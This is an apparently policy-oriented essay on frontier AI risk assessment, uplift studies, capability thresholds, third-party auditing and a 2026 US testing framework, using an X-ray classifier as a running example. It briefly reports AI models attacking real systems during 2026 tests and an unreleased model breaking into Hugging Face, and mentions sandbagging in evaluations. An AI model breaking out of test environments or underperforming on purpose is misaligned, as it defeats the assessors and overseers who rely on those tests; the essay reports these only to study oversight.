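The boundary is most useful for deciding who is responsible for a change. Sun and colleagues describe a September 2025 case in which a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers, not the underlying model, because system-level components they had added had drawn out the material. But the boundary does not show how much a change matters. One new line in a system prompt may alter the drafts more than a small adapter does, and Sun and colleagues do not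 claim to settle when a modification is large enough to create a new model. To find out how much a change matters, the vendor has to rerun the original tests, which FDA calls re-benchmarking.

This only works if the vendor knows something has changed. A developer or cloud company may update a model without telling anyone, and FDA has asked how device manufacturers could detect this. Innolitics favours repeating a test every night. Suppose the vendor runs 200 randomly chosen past cases each night, the usual rate of serious errors is 2%, and an alarm sounds at nine or more errors. False alarms would occur on about 2% of nights. If an update doubled the error rate to 4%, the alarm would sound on about 41% of nights, giving the vendor roughly a 93% chance of noticing within five nights. By then the hospital in the example would have produced nearly 700 reports with the changed model.

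A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before any update would avoid most of that delay. A standard could require developers to offer these terms to anyone who builds on their models. Developers also update small models without notice, so there is no reason to limit this duty to frontier models.

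## Assessing severe risks

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety standards define risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A test of a model's abilities measures neither. For example, a test may show that a frontier model can find security holes in a hospital's network, but the assessor still has to work out who would use that ability, what else they would need, and what might stop them.

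### From an ability to an estimate of harm

Assessors set this out in a threat model. (In ordinary cybersecurity, the term means a study of threats to a system. In frontier AI, it often means a study of the threats a system poses to everyone else.) The entries for the two running examples might look like this:

| Entry | X-ray classifier | Frontier model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A wrong label | Skill at breaking into computer networks |
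| Actor | A doctor who trusts the label | A criminal group with moderate resources |
| Steps | The classifier misses pneumonia, the doctor sends the patient home, and treatment starts late | The group picks a target, gets in, locks important files and demands a ransom |
| Bottleneck | The doctor also has to overlook the patient's other symptoms | Getting in, if the group lacks the skill |
| Likelihood | Counted from past patients | Estimated from past attacks, tests and expert opinion |
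| Severity | One patient becomes more ill, perhaps fatally | Anything from one firm's losses to a closed hospital |
| Safeguards | A radiologist reads every image within a day | The model's refusals, monitoring of accounts, the target's own defences |

A small calculation, with invented figures, shows how the entries fit together. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransom attempts a year, and each attempt has three steps with success rates of 50%, 4% and 50%. They will succeed about

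1,000 × 0.50 × 0.04 × 0.50 = 10

times a year. At $2 million per attack, the expected loss is $20 million. A model that made the 50% steps easier could at most double the number of attacks for each step. A model that made the 4% step certain would multiply it by 25. In general, perfecting a step with success rate *p* multiplies the total by 1/*p*, so the bottleneck is the step with the lowest rate.

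Suppose a new model raises the 4% to 12%, which gives 30 attacks a year. If the developer's safeguards deny this help in 80% of attempts, the total falls to 14. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but it adds 20 attacks a year without the safeguards and four with them. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a model that saves criminals time may lead them to make more attempts.

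Several AI companies use threat models to decide which tests to run and which safeguards to build, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The classifier's developer can fill in the same entries in an afternoon, mostly from hospital records.

The classifier harms patients one at a time. At the hospital with 100 pneumonia cases per 1,000 patients, it misses five, and each miss delays treatment by up to a day, or longer if the radiologist misses it too. The total harm can grow large if a thousand hospitals install classifiers that miss the same kinds of cases. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes such correlated failures among the factors that can make harm from AI severe. But hospitals have a chance to notice the pattern and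 switch the classifier off.

The Frontier Model Forum is concerned about harms in biology and cybersecurity that may be irreversible, fast and large. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. An assessor therefore has to estimate the likelihood of such harms from indirect evidence instead of waiting to count the first few cases.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways to gather that evidence, based mainly on the practice of the Forum's member firms.

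The least resource-intensive way to assess severe risks is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. The developer can accept the new model if it is less capable in every area than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it will have the same safeguards as an about equally capable model that those safeguards made safe.

The comparison relies on benchmarks. Testers prompt both models the same way, check for contamination, and make sure a low score reflects inability rather than refusals or sandbagging. New benchmarks keep appearing, such as DualChem, which Scale published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way for US agencies to judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

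The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmarks are a weak guide to harm. Hacking exercises cover only part of a real attack, and a biology quiz can't show whether somebody could obtain the materials. A model may also gain an ability that existing benchmarks don't measure. The Forum suggests, for example, that a model may need a thorough assessment if it accepts a new type of input that could help with laboratory work, even if its general scores are below the frontier.

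Small increases can also add up when a developer compares each model only with the one before it. If a developer accepts each new model because it scores only 4% higher than the last, the fifth new model will score about 22% higher than the original. The Forum proposes setting in advance an increase in scores, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment. The score trigger works only if the developer measures the increase from the last model it fully assessed.

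A bottleneck assessment tests the particular skill an attacker would need but lacks. Experts first study past cases to identify the barrier, such as a novice's lack of practical laboratory skill. Testers then build a safe task that requires a similar skill and measure how well people of known expertise do on it. They test a version of the model with its refusals reduced, using as much elicitation as the attacker could realistically manage. If a novice with the model still does far worse than an expert, testers can conclude that the barrier remains.

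If every attacker must pass the barrier, a single failure there is enough to show that the model does not open up that scenario. But the experts may have chosen the wrong barrier. For example, a criminal who can't break into a network may be able to buy access from someone who already has. The conclusion also assumes that people well below expert level pose little risk. It doesn't hold indefinitely, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin or giving the result an expiry date.

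In a threat simulation assessment, people carry out a safe imitation of a large part of the scenario from beginning to end, some with the model and some without. The method doesn't depend on anyone having identified the right bottleneck. It can also quantify the risk and show whether a proposed safeguard would reduce it, but it takes much longer than a benchmark and needs many participants.

The Forum suggests starting with cheap methods, moving to more expensive ones, and stopping once the evidence shows that the risk is low enough, though it notes that developers often mix the methods in practice. This order saves money, but if a benchmark wrongly suggests that a model is safe, testing ends there, whereas a false alarm only leads to more testing. The Forum therefore advises developers to send a model on to the next stage when its safety is in doubt.

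A hospital already does something like the relative assessment when it compares a new version of the classifier with the old one on the same images. It does not need the other two assessments, which examine what a person could do with a model's help. But the developer of a narrow biological model might need them, so they are not only for general-purpose AI.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Developers set out in a frontier AI framework what they will do with the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) uses "threshold" to mean a predefined level of risk at which the developer must take further action. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which name an ability that would matter in a threat scenario if there were no other barriers. A typical one is the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help with a chemical,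 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

If an assessment shows that a model has the ability being tested, some frameworks require a specified set of safeguards. Others require a further assessment of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published frameworks by April 2025. By February 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had a framework that named advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

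Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds use ability as a stand-in for risk. Two models may be equally good at hacking, but if one developer offers its model only to vetted hospitals and the other publishes the weights, the risks are very different. The review found that company frameworks focus on what models can do and address less systematically who gets access, with which tools and in what setting. A safeguard is also harder to justify, or to set at the right strength, if nobody has linked it to a specific way that harm could occur.

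The substitution makes practical sense because a developer can measure an ability before release but usually can't measure the likelihood of an attack. A threshold that people can check may well be more useful than a limit on a risk that nobody can estimate. But "significant help" still leaves the developer to decide how much help is significant.

Results can also be inconclusive. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones and calls for stronger safeguards in the yellow zone. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and said any further claim would require detailed threat modelling. A framework needs a rule for this outcome, because a developer who treats "not shown to be dangerous" as "safe" has an incentive to test less.

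The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with part of the problem by requiring a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for weak elicitation, abilities that improve after the test, and safeguards that people get round.

General guidance on AI already covers catastrophic risks. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Barrett and colleagues quote, organisations should safely stop development and deployment when "catastrophic risks are present", until they can manage the risks. This rule applies to classifiers and frontier models alike, but to follow it, a developer must be able to recognise such a risk. Barrett and colleagues add guidance on this for general-purpose models, including on foreseeable misuse, red teams and limits set in advance.

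### Uplift studies

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure how much a model helps people. Researchers recruit participants about as skilled as the actor in the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and internet access, but only one can use the model. Graders who don't know which group a participant was in then score the results.

If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of two. A report should give both figures, since a rise from 1% to 2% is also a factor of two. The measured uplift depends on the comparison condition as much as on the model. If the people without the model also had no internet access, the measured uplift would include the benefit of information they could have looked up online.

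*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this sort. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented a longer virology project. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

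The trial was too small to show that the models didn't help. Only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks, and a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with the models to six points better. The models might therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but it provides little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

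An uplift study may take months to organise, run and analyse, and developers now release models faster than that. Ziosi and colleagues add that realistic evaluations are costly and may be a security risk, and that companies often do too little to investigate how much their models help people, including with hacking.

In November, NIST released draft guidance on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, for comment. The term covers more than weapons, as NIST has also used it for gains in workers' productivity, when announcing a collaboration with OpenMined. A trial of whether a model helps clerks process claims needs randomly assigned groups, a fair comparison condition and enough participants, just as a trial in biology does. Rules on those points could therefore apply to models of any size. Studies of severe risks also need rules on how to find a harmless substitute for a dangerous task and which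 results to keep confidential.

### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk, like the result of an uplift study, is a difference. It equals *R* − *B*, where *R* is the risk with the new model available and *B* is the risk in the situation chosen for comparison. People disagree about which situation to use for comparison.

Suppose that 15% of participants succeed in a simulated attack with a new model, and that the developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the model adds five percentage points or more. These figures are also invented:

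| Comparison | Success rate in the comparison | Risk added by the new model | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine and library, no AI | 4% | 11 points | Yes |
| The developer's previous model | 11% | 4 points | No |
| The best rival model already on sale | 14% | 1 point | No |

Developers make several valid comparisons when they assess severe risks. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models.

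The case for comparing a model with its rivals is that withholding it may achieve little if attackers can use another that is almost as good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) adds that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also warns that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". In the example, if ten successive models each beat the best model on sale by one point, the success rate rises from 14% to 24% without any model reaching the five-point limit.

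European transport regulators also use a moving baseline, but theirs does not allow risk to increase. As Ziosi and colleagues describe the rule, a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing one. Marginal risk, as AI developers use it, allows each model to add a little more risk.

The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A standard could at least require every developer to report a comparison with no AI, whatever other comparison it bases its decision on. Regulators could then see the total rise in risk across the industry. Keeping AI out of the control group takes some work, because search engines now give AI-written answers that researchers have to switch off.

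The classifier also has a baseline, usually the radiologist working without it or the product it replaces, and the hospital can measure how either performs on its own patients. A competitor's carelessness would not make the classifier's mistakes more acceptable.

### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

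Epoch AI (June 2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. A developer that scheduled its assessments by extending the trend would have expected such a model in about November. This is a good reason to reassess models when scores rise, as well as on scheduled dates.

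Epoch AI also found that the practical gain in *finding* flaws was unclear. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps in a threat model. Help with exploiting flaws could greatly increase the number of attacks if attackers already know of more flaws than they have the skill to exploit, but it will matter less if they know of too few. The evidence therefore justified re-examining the bottlenecks, but it did not show that the model was better at every part of hacking and could not show how much damage to expect.

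Skill at exploiting flaws also helps the people who repair them, and the Frontier Model Forum says that firms have to weigh this benefit when they set safeguards. Giving defenders access first was one way to do so. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). It thus treated two models of similar ability differently, according to who could use them and with what protection, a difference that a capability threshold alone can't capture.

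### Few data and older methods

Sceptics are right that estimates of severe risk rest on very little data. Suppose an assessor multiplies three uncertain quantities, such as the number of attempts, the chance of getting in and the damage from a successful attack. If each could be a third of the best guess or three times as much, the result could be from 1/27 of the best guess to 27 times as much. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the range would still run from about a seventh of the best guess to seven times as much. A single figure for the expected harm would hide this range. The calculation is more useful for showing which step matters most and which uncertainty is worth working to reduce.

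Incident records are little help in assessing severe risks. Most rely on voluntary reporting, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they can't include kinds of incident that have never happened. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work.

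Other industries have assessed rare disasters for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. When a risk falls between limits like these, general risk standards call for reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

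Nobody flies an aircraft for billions of hours to check such a figure. Engineers use methods such as fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the failures that would have to occur together. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours and a crash requires all three to fail in the same hour, the chance is

(1/1,000)³ = one in a billion

per hour. The engineers can measure each component's failure rate, and they look hard for anything that could disable all three systems at once.

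The same kind of tree can be used for frontier models, but most of the probabilities it needs are missing. Even with better data, attackers would still differ from failing machine parts. Unlike a worn bearing, an attacker who fails at one step may try another route, and one trick that defeats a safeguard may work for everybody who copies it. The probabilities are therefore seldom independent, and they change when attackers learn.

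Researchers have begun to adapt the methods anyway. Ziosi and colleagues describe a procedure that divides a scenario into steps, estimates each step without AI, and then uses benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how much AI changes it. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyber risk. The example of older industries is a good argument against inventing a new theory of risk for frontier AI, but a weaker one against separate guidance, because aviation and nuclear power share methods such as fault trees with other fields but each has its own limits and data.

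Ziosi and colleagues also identify gaps in the general standards. Those written for AI mainly address narrow systems and start from the intended use, while methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature. There is little guidance on turning a test result into an estimate of risk, and little evidence on how well the newer safeguards work.

The review separates gaps of this kind into those where experts have not agreed, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations don't follow existing guidance. It puts the failure to plan for foreseeable misuse in the last group. A standard for frontier AI could spell out that duty more fully, but the main problem is getting developers to carry it out. Where experts disagree, as they do about how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, a detailed rule might commit developers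 to a method too early. NIST kept methods out of its outline for this reason.

### Common harms

Focusing on catastrophic risks can also divert money and staff from work on everyday harms. Testing a model against a capability threshold for weapons won't show that it rejects good job applicants because of their names. Some everyday harms are hard to express as a probability and a severity. Ziosi and colleagues cite doubts about doing so for discrimination and other human rights violations.

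Barrett and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining severe harm more broadly, to include bias that recurs across many systems and damage to democratic processes as well as weapons and loss of control. The same biased model may screen applicants for thousands of employers, none of whom will see the whole effect. A developer who looks only for dramatic events may also miss it.

Assessing different kinds of harm requires different people. A biology trial needs virologists, for example, while a hospital is better placed to study how its radiologists use draft reports. The assessments therefore compete mostly for budgets and managers' attention. A standard could make that competition visible by requiring the developer to list the harms it chose not to assess, with its reasons, in the same document as its results on weapons and hacking.

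## Who checks the results, and against what

A developer usually tests a model to make a decision, such as whether to release it or which safeguards to add. The developer can change the test halfway through or stop once the answer seems clear enough. Conformity assessment has to convince people outside the company, so the assessor fixes the requirements and method beforehand and keeps records that others can check.

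One set of measurements can serve both purposes, but customers have good reason to trust the developer's own figures less, because the developer chose which tests to run and which results to publish. Outsiders already test frontier models quite often, but there is no agreed way to certify them.

### From requirement to certificate

Standards bodies sort conformity assessment by who does it. A supplier can declare that its own product conforms, a buyer can check the product, or both can rely on an independent third party. The third-party route usually has five steps:

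1. A standards body, a regulator or a group of buyers writes a requirement precise enough to check.
2. An accreditation body examines whether the assessor is competent and impartial. International standards set out what to look for, including ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17065 for organisations that certify products.
3. The assessor gathers evidence by testing the product and inspecting records.
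4. Someone who did not do the testing reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate.
5. The assessor checks from time to time that the product still conforms, and withdraws the certificate if it doesn't.

Suppose several hospitals want such a certificate for the X-ray classifier, on top of whatever their regulator demands. They require the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals to be at least 95% for sensitivity and 90% for specificity. An accredited laboratory holds 1,000 X-rays that show pneumonia and 2,000 that don't. Three radiologists have read each one, and the developer has never seen any of them. Version 3.1 of the classifier flags 968 of the X-rays that show pneumonia and clears 1,840 of those that don't. The lower ends are then about 95.7% for sensitivity and 90.8% for specificity, so it passes.

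The certificate lists the classifier version, patient groups and X-ray machines it covers. When version 3.2 comes out, the laboratory can test it on the same images in an afternoon. If the developer keeps submitting versions, the laboratory should replace some of the images, because the developer learns a little about the test set from each pass or fail. The certificate covers verification only, so each hospital still has to validate the classifier for itself.

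The laboratory keeps its images secret, but the hospitals publish the requirement, the pass mark and the kind of images that qualify. School examinations work the same way, with a public syllabus and secret questions.

### Where a frontier model strains the chain

Requirements for frontier models often call for judgement. A typical company threshold is whether a model gives a novice "significant help" with a weapon, and two honest assessors could disagree about that. The need for judgement doesn't rule out certification. Financial auditors have long had to decide whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view, but they have detailed accounting rules, decades of precedent and a regulator who can punish bad work. An assessor of a frontier model has little of this, and may have to measure the company against a policy that the company wrote, which will be easy to meet if it promises little.

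Qualified assessors are also scarce. A laboratory that certifies the classifier needs radiologists and a statistician, whereas testing a frontier model for severe risks requires hackers, virologists, machine-learning engineers and a secure workplace. Even experienced assessors don't always test safely. Models attacked real systems during tests in 2026 at Irregular, a specialist firm, and at the UK's AI Security Institute. Accreditors would need to examine how assessors contain a model as well as how they score it.

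The developer also doesn't want its weights on another organisation's computers, where someone might steal them, and the assessor doesn't want its secret questions on the developer's computers, where they may end up in the next model's training data. The laboratory can load the classifier onto a machine with no network connection. A frontier model needs so much hardware that the assessor will often have to use the developer's, and then has to trust the developer about which model is answering.

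An assessor may also be unable to publish the evidence for its most important findings. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. An assessor with such a finding could publish the conclusion, but readers would have to accept it without seeing how the assessor reached it.

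Results also go out of date quickly. Suppose an assessment takes ten weeks and the developer replaces the model every twelve. If the assessor starts on release day, the certificate will cover the current model for only two weeks in twelve. Starting before release would help, provided the developer stops changing the model in the meantime.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) offers the most detailed answer to these problems. It proposes that auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art.

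The auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour by the system;
- theft of the model or of users' data;
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction or encouragement of self-harm.

They would examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models that only its own staff use. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

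Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their findings. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

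The levels are useful mainly because they show what an audit did *not* establish. At a low level, a finding that a model can't break into a hospital's network may mean only that the auditor failed to get the model to do it, using a version that the company supplied. To say much more, an auditor might need records of the model's training, access to its internal workings, interviews with staff, and accounts of how the company used its computing power, which could reveal a model nobody had mentioned. Brundage and colleagues list all of these as possible kinds of access. They suggest protecting the most sensitive material by letting a few auditors read it on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or by having an AI system summarise it for them.

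Each finding would come with its assumptions and would expire automatically when one of them stopped being true. Slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, would get a thorough review periodically and after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change quickly. Boards and some regulators could read the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version.

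The proposal also deals with auditors' independence, since a company that pays for its audit can look for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of passing a company that should fail, and their mistakes are independent. If such a company hires five auditors, it has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one favourable report, and it can leave the unfavourable ones unpublished. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

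The two highest levels still need technical work. The field also has to train many more auditors without lowering standards, give companies reasons to accept audits, and keep audits from turning into a checklist. Not every co-author endorses every claim, and some work for organisations that test models or insure against AI risks, which could gain from a requirement for audits. As with the Frontier Model Forum's letter, that possible gain is a reason to judge the account of the problem separately from the proposed remedy.

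### A prototype for any AI system

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) start instead with a procedure for AI systems in general. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because, as they use the terms, an audit examines a system's results after deployment and identifies failures, while assurance also covers the system's development, continues throughout its life and helps developers improve it. Brundage and colleagues include most of that in what they call an audit, so the two groups differ more in terminology than in substance.

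Kim and colleagues' prototype has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring; a set of questions for the assessor to ask those people; a rubric of good practice for grading the system; and a standard report with recommendations. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The pilots revealed problems specific to each system, and six experts interviewed about the prototype were broadly positive. This is early evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, and neither pilot involved a company with dangerous AI capabilities to conceal.

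Under both proposals, outside assessors would examine the developer's process as well as the system's behaviour, follow a defined procedure, repeat the assessment as the system changes, and report in a standard format. They would eventually belong to a trained profession with accepted standards. An assessor could examine the X-ray classifier in the same way, for example by asking how the developer chose the training images and who at the hospital handles complaints.

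The two proposals differ on how far to trust the organisation under assessment. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which might include a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues would require independence from the company, and their higher levels allow for the possibility that the company is lying. They also put much more effort into protecting secrets. Kim and colleagues' general prototype gives more attention to the people a system affects, such as applicants for housing, whom an auditor focused on the theft of model weights could easily overlook.

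### Executive Order 14409

The US government has meanwhile set up its own check, which follows neither model. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop both a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models.

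| Question | Answer in the order |
|---|---|
| Who develops the classified benchmark? | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting White House officials and NIST |
| Who decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model"? | The director of the NSA, after consulting CISA and White House officials |
| What can developers provide? | Access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners" |
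| Who are the trusted partners? | Organisations that the developer and the government choose together for early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure |
| Can the government require a licence? | Nothing in that section of the order authorises one |

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous skill in biology could fall below the threshold. Thirty days may be enough for automated hacking tests, but not for an uplift study with human participants. The benchmark's official purpose is to identify which models the government should examine. This is narrower than certification, and the order doesn't define what would make a model safe.

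The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments that developers can choose to undergo before release. The document, the testing metrics and the starting date remained secret, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that the text is not meant to restrict open models once they have been released.

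Little more has become public since. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says revealed the framework only "very partly". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may share models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

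### One authority, secret rules

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to notice. Partly for this reason, the body that writes a requirement, the laboratory that tests against it and the organisation that accredits the laboratory are usually separate.

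The Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and leave the final decision to government agencies. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Even so, a second assessment could catch technical errors. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a frontier model is valuable and nobody can currently tell who qualifies.

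The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, and VandeHei could not find out why the administration keeps so much of the process secret. One possible reason is that hacking tasks would soon enter training data if published. The NSA's tasks might also reveal security flaws or methods that it wants to keep to itself, and a developer could use a published threshold to keep its model's score just below it.

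These are good reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, as the X-ray laboratory hides its images. They don't explain why the rest of the framework has to be secret, such as who makes each decision, how long it takes and how a developer can challenge it. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up NIST's AI centre and now runs an AI company, goes further and wants the safety benchmarks themselves to be public and understandable. That would let outsiders check the government's work, but it would bring back the problem of contamination for hacking tests.

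Secrecy would matter less if the reviews were only advisory, but evidence is growing that they aren't. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models on 12 June, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank, which is strongly critical of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its argument that other developers would read the episode as a threat is plausible, but rests mostly on timing. VandeHei has since reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government is in practice approving models against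 requirements that customers and the public can't read.

Other changes this autumn pointed towards private auditors. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. This is close to how company accounts are checked. But the accord is two pages long, so the companies will have to settle most of what makes an audit useful, including the auditor's qualifications and access. They agreed to meet regularly to work on standards.

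The government also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by mid-October the force had begun work on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents.

### Mostly the same rules, with deeper access

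An outside check on a frontier model can follow the same basic rules as one on the X-ray classifier. The assessor should be independent and demonstrably competent, work from a requirement set before the test, and state which version the result covers and when it expires. Frontier AI lacks an "auditor of auditors" to check the assessors, but that role is already established in other fields. NIST could cover most of this by citing existing international standards for assessors.

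The extra rules should cover access and expertise. They would have to specify what a developer must show the assessor, who can handle model weights and dangerous findings, how much of the report the public can read, and whether the assessment includes models that only the developer's staff use. Some of these rules would also suit a narrow model that designs viruses, because publishing its test results could be just as dangerous.

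However, giving auditors more access won't make up for a missing requirement. An auditor who can read every file at a company but has no agreed definition of "significant help" can describe what the model did and give an opinion on it. Before an auditor could certify the model, somebody would have to settle that definition and publish enough of it for people relying on the certificate to know what the model passed.

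## Which models a separate standard would cover

A developer can follow extra rules for frontier models only if it can tell whether its model is one. The Frontier Model Forum's letter gives no criterion for deciding this. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the distance from the leading models, measured dangerous capability, and breadth of tasks.

### Training compute

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer's extra duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from theft, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Mapping General-Purpose AI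 Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

For a large "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a developer can estimate the compute *C* from the number of parameters *P* and training tokens *D*:

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need

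6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

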